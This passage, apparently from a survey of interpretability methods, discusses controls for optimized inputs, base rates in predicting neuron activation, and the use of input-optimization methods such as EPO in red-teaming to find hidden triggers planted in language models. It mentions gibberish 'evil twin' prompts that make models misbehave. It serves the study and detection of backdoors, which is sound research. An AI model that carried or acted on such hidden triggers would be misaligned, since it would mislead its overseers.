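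Predictions on new text are a more demanding test. The researcher writes down the interpretation, takes passages that played no part in forming it, and predicts which ones will activate the unit. The passages should come from more than one corpus, cover the whole range of activations, and reflect how rarely the unit is active. Suppose the researcher correctly predicts activation for 90 percent of the passages that activate the unit and wrongly predicts it for 2 percent of the others. In a test with equal numbers of both, about 98 percent of the predicted activations are correct. If the unit is active in only one passage in 1,000, a test on 100,000 passages gives 90 correct predictions of activation and 1,998 wrong ones, so only about 4 percent are correct.

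Cardoso and colleagues cite evidence that methods based on correlation can produce plausible explanations even for randomly initialized networks. They argue that constructed inputs avoid this problem because they cause the activation. But a search would also find text that causes a neuron with random weights to activate strongly, and a reader might well see a pattern in it. As a control, researchers can run the same search on a copy of the model with random weights, mix the results with those from the trained model, and ask people to interpret both. If the random network's texts seem equally meaningful, readers' impressions are weak evidence of what a unit responds to.

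As a control of this kind for output prompts, Kervadec and colleagues repeated their searches on three randomly initialized copies of the larger model. In nearly every case, the prompts made of real tokens got no facts right, so their effect depended on what the model had learned. This dependence is easier to establish for facts than for hidden units, because a random network has activations to maximize even though it has learned no facts. Random directions in a trained network are another useful control, and in the BERT study they produced patterns as often as neurons did.

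Another check, based on the Snoop Dogg question, is to measure how strongly the optimized text activates other units, relative to each unit's usual range. If it strongly activates many unrelated units, the text is probably unusual in some general way and provides little evidence about the unit under study.

### When unusual inputs are the goal

Some researchers would object that ordinary behaviour is the wrong standard. Thompson and colleagues argue that the text a model receives in use often differs greatly from its training data, sometimes because users are attacking it. They suggest dreaming as a tool for red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its flaws. Someone looking for a rare trigger wants inputs that no corpus contains, so a misspelling like "exmaple" is a useful finding.

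This objection is right, but it doesn't apply to the claim that a particular text makes the model misbehave. Anyone can confirm that claim by running the model on the text, even if the text doesn't resemble ordinary text and nobody understands why it works. The evil twins show that gibberish can have predictable effects on several models, so text isn't harmless just because it looks strange. If the search maximized a hidden unit, however, the researcher still has to show that the text also changes the model's behaviour.

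The quality of the search matters far more for finding hidden triggers than for describing a unit, because people will also draw conclusions from searches that find nothing. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden trigger. If a method finds 90 percent of such triggers, an unsuccessful search lowers that chance to about 1 percent. If it finds only 5 percent, roughly EPO's rate for the one-token password, the chance falls to about 9.5 percent. Researchers should therefore judge a method for finding triggers by how many planted ones it recovers, and a method for describing units by how well its descriptions predict activations on new text. EPO's gibberish could be valuable for finding triggers even if it is nearly useless for describing units.
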